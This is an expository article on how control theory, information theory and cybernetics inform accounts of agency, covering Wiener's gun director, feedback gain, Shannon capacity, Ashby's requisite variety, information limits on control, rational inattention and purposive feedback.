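# Information, Communication and Control Theory in Accounts of Machine Agency

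## Feedback, information and the question of what an agent is

Control theory is the study of how to keep a quantity, such as the speed of an engine or the temperature of a room, at or near a wanted value. Information theory is the study of how much a message can convey and how much of it survives a noisy line. In the 1940s a group of mathematicians, engineers and physiologists combined the two under the name of cybernetics. Since then, people who study minds, organisms and computers have used the combination to say what an agent is. In the loosest sense, an agent is a system that acts for the sake of some goal.

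The line between agents and other things is hard to draw for machines. The dancers on a music box turn through the same steps whatever happens around them. A gun director that follows an aircraft shifts its aim whenever the aircraft turns. The Open University's introductory course *Machines, minds and computers* describes such a device as acting purposefully, "as if it had agency". Both machines consist of parts that push other parts. It is difficult to state what the gun director has that the music box lacks without just attributing the designer's purpose to the machine.

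### From anti-aircraft fire to cybernetics

In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) traced the field back to work on a real gun director. By the start of the Second World War, aircraft flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Extending the plane's course in a straight line worked fairly well until the first shell burst and the pilot began to dodge. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow reasoned that the pilot had limited freedom to dodge, because too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. The plane's path therefore had statistical regularities, which a machine might use to estimate its future course from its past. They worked out which predictor has the smallest average squared error, given the statistics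 of the path.

The predictor never went into service. Wiener reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight, although the principles proved useful for smoothing data. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says more bluntly that the project "was not a success". The way of thinking it produced lasted longer. Wiener and Bigelow had come to believe that voluntary action in people depends on feedback, which engineers used to steer ships, and in 1943 they set out a general view of purpose in a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. They had also concluded that control and communication were a single problem, because a controller can act only on the messages that reach it, whether by wire, mechanical linkage or nerve.

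The name "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman, dates from 1947, and Wiener's book came out the following year. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding work of information theory, appeared the same year. Claude Shannon, of the Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to know how to code messages efficiently, while Wiener wanted to separate signals from noise. By Wiener's account, they reached the idea of measuring information at about the same time.

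### The control loop

In a system that can heat or cool a room, engineers call the room the plant, meaning the thing under control. The temperature the occupant sets is the reference value. The controller is the part that acts to keep the actual temperature at or near that value. A disturbance is any outside influence, such as an open window, that would shift the temperature if the controller did nothing. A thermometer measures the present temperature, and the controller subtracts it from the reference value to get the error. Negative feedback means acting on the error to shrink it. "Negative" means only that the action opposes the error.

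MIT's *Introduction to Feedback System Design* (2016) illustrates open-loop and closed-loop control with a robot that starts eleven metres from a wall and must stop one metre short of it. In the open-loop version, the engineer measures how long the robot takes to cover ten metres and sets a timer to switch it off after that many seconds. This controller uses no information about the present state of the plant, the system being controlled. In the closed-loop version, the robot has a light sensor and stops when a lamp on the wall is as bright as it should be at one metre. If the robot is fitted with larger wheels, the timed version overshoots and may hit the wall, while the version with the sensor still stops in the right place. The timed version also stops in the wrong place if someone moves the starting point, and the version with the sensor does not.

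Closed-loop feedback makes the robot depend on its sensor instead of its wheels and starting point. A brighter lamp on the wall would make the robot with the sensor stop too early, but would not affect the one with the timer. According to MIT, engineers accept this dependence because an accurate sensor is much cheaper than an accurate motor or an unchanging environment.

How strongly should the controller respond to an error? Suppose that at each step it corrects a fraction K of the error it has just measured. What remains is

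next error = (1 − K) × present error.

Let the room start 8 degrees too cold. Positive numbers below mean too cold, and negative numbers too warm.

| Step | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5 | K = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | −12 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −27 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 |

With K = 0.5 the error halves at each step. With K = 1.5 the controller overcorrects, so the room swings between too cold and too warm, but the swings die away. With K = 2.5 each correction makes the error larger. The error shrinks if K is between 0 and 2, and does so without swinging if K is at most 1. All three controllers oppose the error at every step, but this does not guarantee that the error shrinks.

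MIT derives this rule for a crane that moves along a track at a speed proportional to its distance from its target position. Here K is the crane's speed per unit of error multiplied by the time between measurements. Measuring too seldom can therefore make the crane unstable, even if the strength of its response stays the same.

Disturbances complicate matters. If a draught takes one degree out of the room at every step, the error no longer shrinks to nothing. It settles where the correction just balances the loss, at 1/K degrees, which for K = 0.5 means a room permanently 2 degrees too cold. A larger K reduces the shortfall, but K has to stay below 2, so this kind of controller can never get it under half a degree, and close to that limit the swings take very long to die out. (Engineers usually get rid of the remainder by making the controller respond to the accumulated past error as well.)

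Late information does more damage. With K = 1 and fresh readings, the controller removes the whole error in one step. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Designing Control Systems* (2011) analyses a wall-finding robot whose sensor reading is one step old. With the same delay and K = 1, the error in the room would run 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and repeat for ever, because the controller keeps correcting errors that have already gone. The error now settles fastest at K = 0.25, a much gentler response.

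Wiener knew from ships' steering engines that too abrupt a feedback sends the rudder into what he called "wild oscillation". He and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether people ever show anything similar. Rosenblueth replied at once that patients with an injury to the cerebellum may overshoot when they reach for an object and go into a tremor. Wiener took this as a significant confirmation that voluntary movement depends on feedback. A badly adjusted feedback loop would certainly produce these symptoms, but a single match between a disorder and a theory leaves room for other explanations.

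### Measuring what a signal carries

A closed loop depends on what the sensor passes to the controller, so it helps to have a measure of how much that is. Shannon's measure starts from uncertainty. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, and learning which one came up settles exactly one bit. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the average uncertainty is the entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all of them. Take a bent coin that lands heads 89% of the time. Heads is hardly news and settles only 0.17 bits. Tails settles 3.18 bits, but it comes up rarely. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two add up to about 0.50 bits. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of zero.

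The same calculation applies to a sensor that answers yes or no to whether the room is too cold, and is wrong 11% of the time in either direction. If the room is too cold half the time, the controller's uncertainty about the room before the reading is one bit. After a "yes", there is an 89% chance that the room is too cold. These are the same odds as the bent coin's, so half a bit of uncertainty remains. The other half bit is the mutual information between the room and the reading, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

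A sensor that is right 89% of the time provides only half a bit of information because its wrong readings look exactly like its right ones. At an error rate of 50%, it would be right no more often than a tossed coin, and the mutual information would be zero.

Mutual information depends on the room as well as on the sensor. In a room that is too cold 89% of the time, most readings confirm what was already likely, and the same sensor conveys only about 0.21 bits per reading. Its channel capacity is the most it can convey under any pattern of inputs. *Error Correction and Shannon's Noisy Coding Theorem* (Moitra, 2022) gives the capacity of a yes/no channel of this kind as 1 − H(p), where p is the error rate. For p = 0.11, that is about half a bit per use.

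Capacity matters because it is also the limit on reliable communication. Shannon proved in 1948 that at any rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, provided the sender encodes the message in long enough blocks. Above capacity, the chance of decoding a long message correctly falls towards zero. The result was a surprise because the obvious remedy for noise, repetition, becomes less efficient as messages get longer. On a channel that errs 11% of the time, sending each bit five times and taking the majority reduces errors to about 1%, but keeping a longer message entirely free of errors takes more copies of each bit. According to Moitra, most scientists thought that any scheme would have this problem. On the same channel, the codes Shannon proved to exist need only a little over two uses per bit. His proof does not construct a practical code, and a controller can seldom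 benefit fully from such codes anyway, because waiting for a long block adds a delay that disrupts the control loop.

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. He wrote on his opening page that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", because a telephone line has to work for whichever message someone chooses. As a result, a sensor that reports whether the room is too cold can have exactly the same capacity as one that reports whether the last car to pass was red, although only the first is useful to a thermostat. Shannon's measure gives the strength of a link between two variables. Explaining what a signal is about, or what a machine is trying to do, requires something more.

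### Four conditions of agency

Loops and bits describe how a machine works. Whether the machine is an agent also depends on what the word requires, and here the standard reference is a paper of 2009. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, complained that existing definitions leaned on terms such as "perceiving", "acting" and "goal" that needed defining just as badly. They proposed three conditions of their own. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, most of them at Google DeepMind, split the last of these in two, which gives a convenient checklist:

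- The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
- It is the source of its own actions.
- It has a goal or norm.
- It adjusts its actions to that goal in the light of what happens to it.

Barandiaran and colleagues tested their three conditions on difficult cases. A gas in a container fails the first condition because its only boundary is the one the container imposes. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come entirely from a well-defined individual, but they are not actions because they are not governed by any norm of that person's. A kitten being warmed by its mother gets just what its body needs, but the mother is doing the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

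The condition that an agent be the source of its own actions proved hard to define. Barandiaran and colleagues settled for a requirement weaker than causation, that an agent, at least at some moments, changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. Supplying the energy cannot be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still flying somewhere. Statistical influence does not settle the question either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path through the air.

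The checklist also obscures a disagreement about whether a system must produce its own boundary and norm. The 2009 paper requires this, so a robot does not qualify if its designer decided what counts as the robot and what counts as success. The argument for the requirement is that if every boundary needed an observer to draw it, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Abel and colleagues drop the requirement and argue that someone has to make a choice before any of the four conditions can apply.

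Five accounts of agency draw on this material but differ over which parts matter. The oldest equates pursuing a goal with using negative feedback to close the gap between the present state and the goal. Another adds that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. A more recent account measures agency by a system's influence over the future, for instance by how much information its actions can carry about what it will later observe. Researchers who start from biology argue that a system has goals of its own only because it must keep acting to continue existing. Others treat agency as a feature of how we describe a system, so the same device may be an agent under one description and a mere mechanism under another.

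## How much information a controller needs

The five accounts differ on what makes a system an agent, but they are all compatible with a few theorems about how much information a controller needs. These theorems rest on counting and probability. They hold for a gun director, a bacterium or a person, and they don't require the controller to want anything.

### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a good regulator (his word for a controller) keeps information about disturbances from reaching the quantity it regulates. He imagined a buyer choosing between two water baths, each meant to hold its water at a steady temperature. The buyer tests both for a day against similar disturbances and compares the temperature records. One record varies enough to show when a cold draught reached the bath. The better bath's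 record is almost flat, so the buyer can't tell from it when the disturbances occurred.

Ashby measured how much gets through by counting the distinguishable states a thing can take. He called this number, or its logarithm, the thing's variety. He described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance fixes the row, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In the table below, a room loses between zero and three degrees and the heater has two settings. The entries show how many degrees the room ends up above or below the reference value.

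| Heat lost | Heater off | Heater adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |

The best rule is to leave the heater off for losses of 0 and 1 and turn it on for losses of 2 and 3. The room then ends up at 0, −1, 0 and −1, so four disturbances produce only two outcomes. No rule can reduce this to one outcome, because no number appears twice in the same column, so two columns can give the same outcome for at most two of the four disturbances.

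The law of requisite variety is the general form of this argument. Suppose that under any one fixed response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then with r disturbances and c responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below r/c. If V stands for variety measured as a logarithm, and the subscripts O, D and R for outcomes, disturbances and responses, the law reads

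V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

The room has 2 bits of disturbance and the heater has 1 bit of response, so at least 1 bit of variety remains. The heater would need four settings to cancel every loss exactly.

The law concerns the number of different outcomes, regardless of which are good. If the heater added one degree instead of two, the only way to have just two different outcomes would be a rule that gave 0, 0, −2 and −2. A rule that gave 0, 0, −1 and −2 would leave more variety but keep the room warmer.

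The assumption about fixed responses also matters. Suppose thick walls soften the weather, so that the four outcomes with the heater off are 0, 0, −1 and −1. A heater with two settings, off and one degree of heating, can then hold the room at exactly 0 against all four disturbances. Ashby allowed for such cases by subtracting a further term, the logarithm of the number of disturbances that share an outcome when the response stays fixed. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, omits this term and is false in general. A bacterium looking for food can do little more than raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet it copes with a complicated environment.

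Having enough settings is of no use to a regulator that cannot tell which disturbance has occurred. Ashby's probabilistic version of the law takes this into account. In current notation it amounts to

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R),

where D is the disturbance, R the response, E the outcome, and I(D;R) the mutual information between disturbance and response. A heater that switched between its settings at random would have plenty of variety but no mutual information with the weather, and would remove none of the uncertainty. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, recalled that he had noticed only after finding the law that it was related to a theorem of Shannon's. A correction channel, meaning an extra line for repairing a garbled message, can remove no more noise than the amount of information it carries.

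An exercise in the 1956 book applies the law on a larger scale. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. He has ten signallers, who each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, while the divisions' possible manoeuvres amount to ten million. If every manoeuvre calls for its own response, complete regulation is impossible. The channel for his orders carries even less, at 360,000 bits a day.

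Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law is a "limited tautology" and not generally applicable. Ashby had already granted part of this when he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and concerns only how one can arrange the entries of a table. A theorem can still be useful, but Dewhurst's criticism does apply to loose uses of the law. Anyone who applies it to an army or a government first has to establish empirically that the disturbances it faces require different responses.

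### What a bit of feedback is worth

Ashby's regulator measures each disturbance before it takes effect, whereas a thermostat usually measures only the resulting temperature. If the thermostat kept the temperature perfectly constant, its readings would carry no information about draughts, and it would have nothing to act on. Analysing this kind of feedback requires a theorem about controllers that measure the system they control.

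Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published one in 2000. They measured success by how far the controller lowers the entropy of the plant, because a controller that steers a plant from many possible states into a few has reduced the uncertainty about it. Write X for the state of the plant before the controller acts and C for the action the controller chooses. Then

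ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

With feedback, a controller can reduce entropy by at most the largest reduction possible without feedback plus the mutual information between the plant and the controller. Each bit of information about the plant therefore lets the controller reduce entropy by at most one extra bit.

In their example, the plant is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can only keep it or flip it. Without a sensor, the controller cannot reduce the bit's entropy, because the bit remains equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the controller always keeps it, always flips it, or flips it at random. The open-loop term is therefore zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the bit whenever it reads 1, so the bit always ends up at 0. The controller has then gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy, which is the most the limit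 allows.

The yes/no sensor that errs 11% of the time supplies about half a bit of information. Under the same rule, the plant ends at 1 whenever the sensor errs, so about half a bit of uncertainty remains and the controller again reaches the limit.

It does not always do so. Suppose the bit is already 0 in 89% of cases, so that the same sensor conveys only about 0.21 bits. If the controller acts on the readings, the bit ends up at 1 in 11% of cases, the same as if the controller had left it alone, and no other rule does better. The controller cannot use the information to improve control, because even a reading of 1 only makes the two states equally likely. The theorem limits how much control information can add, but does not guarantee that a controller can reach that limit.

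The 2000 paper left it unclear which starting conditions the open-loop term refers to. In a longer paper of 2001, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defined the term as the best any single action could do from any starting distribution whatever. A small example shows why they had to. A marble is under one of four cups, each equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. The controller has two moves:

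- The first move brings the marble to cup 1 if it is under cup 1 or 2, and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- The second move brings it to cup 1 if it is under cup 3 or 4, and otherwise shifts it from cup 1 to 3 or from cup 2 to 4.

If the controller makes either move blindly, the marble ends up under cup 1 half the time and under cups 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each. This leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty, only half a bit less than before. If the controller first learns whether the marble is under the first two cups or the last two, which is one bit of information, it can choose the matching move, and the marble always ends up under cup 1. Entropy then falls by 2 bits, more than the 1.5 bits the inequality seems to allow (half a bit from a blind move plus one bit of information).

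This went wrong because the reading changed the starting point. Once the reading narrows the marble's location to cup 1 or 2, the controller is in effect an open-loop controller facing two possibilities instead of four, and its first move then removes a whole bit. The open-loop term has to cover every situation a reading might leave the controller in, so here it is 1 bit, and the total is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The proof follows the same reasoning. For each reading, the controller can remove at most the open-loop maximum from the remaining uncertainty, and averaging over the readings gives the inequality.

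The theorem covers a single round of measuring and acting. When a controller measures repeatedly, much of the information it gets may be redundant, as when a thermometer is read twice in the same second. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) gives the corresponding formula for many rounds, which counts only the information each reading adds to that from the earlier control actions.

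Entropy is also an incomplete measure of control. A heating system that always drove a room to 40 degrees would leave no uncertainty about the temperature, but the room would be uninhabitable. Touchette and Lloyd therefore described the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

### Plants that run away

Some plants amplify uncertainty. The open-loop term is then negative, and the controller needs a steady supply of information just to keep the uncertainty from growing.

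Touchette and Lloyd tested this in simulation on the logistic map, a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by r·x·(1 − x). For r around 3.78, the sequence is chaotic, and the distance between nearby values grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. Their controller nudged r slightly whenever x came close to a target value. Their theorem implies that the controller can't hold x within an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the sensor's resolution. In about 10,000 simulated runs for each setting, the controller came close to this limit when the sensor rounded its readings. When the sensor added random noise instead, the interval was much wider, because readings from different states overlapped.

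Control engineers arrived at a similar limit from a practical problem, in which the sensor and the controller are in different places and communicate over a digital link. Suppose the plant is linear, so that doubling its present state doubles its next one. Its behaviour then depends on a set of growth factors (the eigenvalues, in mathematical terms), each of which multiplies one component of the state at every step. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit Nair and Evans with the condition for stabilising such a plant over a link that carries R bits per step:

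R > Σ log₂ |growth factor|,

where the sum runs over the factors of size one or more. Engineers call this the data-rate theorem. A plant with growth factors of 4, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The component that halves at each step dies out by itself and costs nothing.

The reason is easiest to follow with a single quantity that quadruples at every step. Suppose the controller knows only that the quantity is within 10 units of its target. The sensor divides this range into M equal parts and reports which part contains the true value. The controller then corrects for the middle of that part, which leaves an uncertainty of 10/M either way. The plant multiplies this by 4, and a disturbance adds up to 1 unit more. The new uncertainty is

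4 × 10/M + 1.

With four possible messages, or exactly 2 bits, the uncertainty grows from 10 to 11, 12, 13 and so on without limit. With five messages it falls from 10 to 9, then 8.2, and approaches 5. With eight it falls from 10 to 6, 4 and 3, and approaches 2. Information beyond the minimum makes control more precise, but with less than the minimum the controller cannot keep the uncertainty bounded.

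*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that the smallest workable number of messages is the growth factor rounded down, plus one. For a factor of 4, that is five messages, or about 2.3 bits. If the number of messages may vary from step to step, any average rate above 2 bits is enough.

The proof also covers disturbances of unlimited size, provided that very large ones are rare enough. A sensor with a fixed range would fail because a disturbance would eventually push the state outside that range, and the plant would then amplify the error faster than the controller could correct it. In the proof's scheme, the sensor sometimes uses a message only to report whether the state is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and widens the range until it includes the state again. This takes only one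 bit per step for any growth factor below 2, because the controller stores earlier messages and uses them to interpret the current bit.

A heated room needs no information to remain stable. If the heating fails, the room drifts towards the outside temperature and settles there, so its growth factor is below one and the theorem requires zero bits. Keeping the room at 20 degrees still requires information, as Ashby's law shows. A broom balanced upright on a hand needs information even to remain stable, because any uncorrected tilt grows until the broom falls.

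Noise on the link raises the requirement further. Suppose the quantity that quadruples at each step is controlled over a link that sends ten bits per step but loses one packet in ten at random. The link's Shannon capacity is nine bits per step, far more than the two bits needed without noise. The chance of losing n packets in a row is 0.1ⁿ, while the squared error grows by a factor of 16ⁿ over those n steps. Their product is 1.6ⁿ, so the average squared error grows without limit. If the link lost only one packet in twenty, the product would be 0.8ⁿ and the average squared error would stay bounded.

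Shannon's capacity is the wrong measure here because approaching it can require long blocks, and errors in an unstable plant grow during the delay. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter replaced it with a stricter measure, "anytime capacity", which requires the receiver's chance of error about each past message to keep falling over time, fast enough to outpace the growth of errors in the plant. In their analysis, each unstable growth factor requires its own reliable stream of messages.

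These results concern linear plants. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, a 2019 paper, stresses that for nonlinear plants, holding the state at a point, keeping it within a region and recovering it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. The theorem also rests on generous assumptions about everything except the link. The version in Caltech's lecture notes places no limit on the memory or processing power of the device that encodes the readings.

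### Decision-makers that pay for information

People often find it harder to take in and use information than to receive it. Anyone with an internet connection can look up interest rates every morning, but few people do. The economist Christopher Sims proposed treating this difficulty as a channel of finite capacity inside the decision-maker. His *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) showed that if people's actions can depend on observations only through such a channel, they will respond to news much as if it were noisy or as if changing course were difficult. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the later literature, in which people choose what to pay attention to.

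A common version puts a price on each bit. If S is the state of the world, A the action and λ the price of a bit, the decision-maker chooses how A should depend on S so as to maximise

expected value − λ × I(S;A).

Suppose a householder decides each morning whether to turn on the heating, and half of the days are cold. The right decision earns 2 units, the wrong one earns nothing, and each bit of information about the weather uses up 1 unit. A householder who never checks the weather averages 1 unit. One who always finds out for certain earns 2 units but uses a full bit, so the net result is also 1. The best plan is to be right 80% of the time, which earns an average of 1.6 units and takes only 0.28 bits, for a net result of 1.32. Removing the remaining errors would earn another 0.4 units but take another 0.72 bits.

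Now suppose that 89% of days are cold. Certainty would cost only half a unit, because the weather is more predictable, and would yield 1.5. Turning on the heating every day without looking yields 1.78, and no plan that involves looking does better. With these payoffs and this cost of information, the householder should not look when at least 80% of days are cold. A rational decision-maker may therefore do best as an open-loop controller. Stevens (2022) lists randomness and inaction among the patterns that rational inattention can explain, and both appear in this example.

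Where does the 80% come from? Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived the general rule. They describe a decision as a shift from prior probabilities p₀(x), which stand for what the decision-maker would do without deliberating, to final probabilities p(x). If U(x) is the value of action x, the best p maximises

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p₀(x)],

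and the solution makes p(x) proportional to p₀(x)·e^(βU(x)). The number β stands for the decision-maker's resources. As β grows, the best action becomes certain, and at β = 0 the decision-maker simply follows habit. In terms of a price per bit, deliberation multiplies the odds between two actions by 2 raised to the difference in their values divided by the price. For the householder that is 2², so even odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the right action.

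The second sum measures how far deliberation moves behaviour away from habit. If habit matches how often the householder takes each action overall, the average of this sum over all mornings equals the mutual information between the weather and the action, so the two formulas agree. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, a 2020 paper on these models, compares the resulting trade-off with a standard curve in information theory that gives the fewest bits needed to describe a signal to a given accuracy. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, apply the comparison to whole sequences of decisions and actions, which they treat as the counterpart of codes in communication.

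Ortega and Braun justify measuring the cost of a decision in bits with three postulates: the cost of bringing about an outcome depends only on its prior probability, rarer outcomes cost more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithmic function of the probability satisfies all three. They illustrate this with a gas molecule in a box, where the work needed to confine the molecule to a fraction of the box grows with the logarithm of that fraction's inverse.

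The doubtful postulate is that only probability matters. A chess player who starts out undecided between two moves shifts by at most one bit in choosing one, whether the position is trivial or takes an hour to work out. The formula measures how much a decision changes behaviour, which can be a poor guide to how much thinking the change required. It is more convincing when the decision-maker is limited by the capacity of a channel, as in Sims's original proposal.

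### Limits on any controller

In Touchette and Lloyd's one-bit example, a logic gate connected to a perfect sensor reaches the theoretical limit. A person given the same task would sometimes get distracted and fall short. If closeness to the limit measured agency, the gate would be more of an agent than the person.

Success in blocking disturbances is no better a test. Ashby put the tortoise's shell and the fencer's parry at two ends of one range, because both keep blows from reaching the vital organs. The shell does so without any information about the attacker, while the fencer has to watch and respond. The difference is real, but a thermostat also measures and responds, so it falls on the fencer's side. Later theories use the same mathematics to make stronger claims, which need their own arguments. Two examples are that a good regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates,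 and that an agent's power lies in the capacity of the channel from its actions to its later observations.

The bounds also don't depend on what the target is or where it comes from. Ashby drew the regulator and the source of its target as separate parts of the system. If the regulator is perfect, whoever sets the target has complete control over the outcome. The occupant of a room can set the thermostat to 18 degrees today and 22 tomorrow, and the thermostat needs just as much information about the draughts in either case.

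## The view that purpose is feedback toward a goal

The theorems about control do not define what it is for a system to have a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), the oldest of the five accounts of agency, proposes that a system acts for a goal when the remaining distance to that goal controls what it does. The paper applies this definition to people, animals and machines.

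### From behaviour to purpose

Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside how an object works inside and studied only how its effects on its surroundings depend on what happens to it. By "behaviour" they meant any change in an object relative to its surroundings. They granted that this was too broad to be useful and narrowed it in four steps:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a gliding bird.
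- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological, or goal-directed in the strict sense, if negative feedback guides it while it is under way.
- Feedback-guided behaviour is predictive if it aims at a future position. An amoeba simply follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be.

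The cat has to predict one path, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought people might differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats the purpose of a person's voluntary act as a physiological fact, even though the words "may interpret" make purpose sound like a matter of taste. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink but does not choose which muscles to tighten. The paper also denies that a machine has a purpose just because someone built it for one. A clock is useful, but its movement does not head towards any final condition. A gun can be fired at random as easily as at a target. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have a purpose, because signals from the target correct its course on the way.

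The account also explains one way purposeful action fails. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared the cerebellar patients who had interested Wiener with a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots it by more each time. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings wider and wider until the water spills. The patient has a goal and corrects every error in the right direction, but still misses. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

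### Causes that come before their effects

Scientists had come to distrust explanations by purpose because these seemed to put the cause after the effect. If a torpedo turns left and hits a ship a minute later, the hit can't have caused the turn. In a torpedo guided by feedback, the turn has a present cause, because the rudder responds to the angle between the torpedo's current course and the direction of the target. That cause is the same whether the torpedo goes on to hit or miss.

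Purpose in this sense is compatible with determinism, since every step around the loop has an ordinary earlier cause. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a similar point about people looking for misplaced car keys. They have a clear goal, but past experience guides them, not the future event of finding the keys.

The view that purpose is feedback toward a goal is probably the most durable part of the 1943 paper. Its weak point is that the paper contradicts itself about whether purpose requires feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but in the same paragraph they described purposeful behaviour without it. One example is a frog striking at a fly, a movement that ends before a signal could travel from the eye through the brain to the muscles. The other is a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp,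 although it cannot detect light.

These statements can be reconciled in two ways. The first is to note that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" requires signals from the goal only "at some time", and the frog sees the fly before it strikes. But looking first and acting afterwards still leaves the strike under open-loop control, because no error during the strike can alter it. The second is to count a series of strikes as the behaviour. A frog that misses and tries again corrects its error, much like a controller that takes a reading only now and then. This works for the frog but not for the machine, because any correction there went through the person who aimed it.

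Some experimenters have cut the nerves that carry sensation from a limb to see whether movement depends on feedback. IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered*, a defence by supporters of a later version of the account, dismisses this research as aimed at a claim nobody ever made, that there can be no behaviour without feedback. That is fair for behaviour in general, but the 1943 sentence about purposeful behaviour comes close to the claim. It is safer to say that feedback is one way to pursue a goal, and an especially effective one when the goal moves or circumstances change.

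### Ashby's homeostat

Feedback helps only if the correction has the right direction and a suitable strength. If an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools a room it should warm, the controller makes every error worse. The controller then needs a different setting, which the faulty loop cannot provide.

W. Ross Ashby, who later stated the law of requisite variety, published a solution in 1940. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, calls it the first paper to bring together the field's central concepts. Ashby started from homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's name for the way a body keeps its temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar steady. He called such quantities essential variables, because a system survives only while they stay within limits. (The further claim that survival is what gives a system goals belongs to a different account of agency.) According to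 Asaro, Ashby built the homeostat in 1947 to demonstrate the idea. Its four connected units searched for a pattern of electric currents in which the whole machine would resist disturbances.

Ashby used the word "ultrastability" for what the homeostat could do. It requires two loops that run at different speeds:

1. The fast loop corrects errors, using whatever settings the controller has at the moment.
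2. The slow loop checks whether the essential variable is within its limits. As long as it is, the slow loop does nothing.
3. When the variable leaves its limits, the slow loop picks new settings at random and lets the fast loop run with them.
4. If the variable stays outside or leaves again, the slow loop picks again. The search ends when the variable remains inside.

The heated room can illustrate this. As before, each step multiplies the error by 1 − K, where K is the strength of the correction. Suppose the limits are 15 degrees either way. After the electrician's mistake K is −0.5, so an error of 8 degrees grows to 12 and then 18, which is outside the limits. The slow loop draws a new K at random, say 2.5, and the error becomes −27. This is also outside the limits, so the loop draws again and gets 0.5. The error then shrinks toward zero, through −13.5, −6.75 and −3.4, and the slow loop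 stops changing K.

The slow loop restores control without information about what the electrician did. It needs only a sign that something is wrong and at least one available setting that works. An engineer therefore does not have to foresee the fault, which is a large advance on the torpedo.

Random search can take very long, however. Suppose a machine has 20 two-way switches that must all be right. If each trial resets all of them, the machine needs about a million trials on average. If each switch is checked separately and stays put once it is right, it needs only two trials on average. Ultrastability is thus practical mainly for problems that break up into nearly separate parts. A slow loop that picks new settings too soon will discard good ones before they have had time to work, and one that waits too long may let an organism die. The homeostat also never changes the limits within which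 it keeps its variables, only how it keeps them there.

### Behaviour as the control of perception

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, blamed a diagram in Wiener's book for much of the confusion about goals. The diagram showed an arrow marked "input" entering the point where the controller computes the error. Psychologists took this input for a stimulus, but it was the reference value, which the user of a machine sets from outside. In an organism, Powers argued, internal processes set the reference value, and an experimenter can't reach it directly. He regarded this internal value as what people ordinarily call a purpose.

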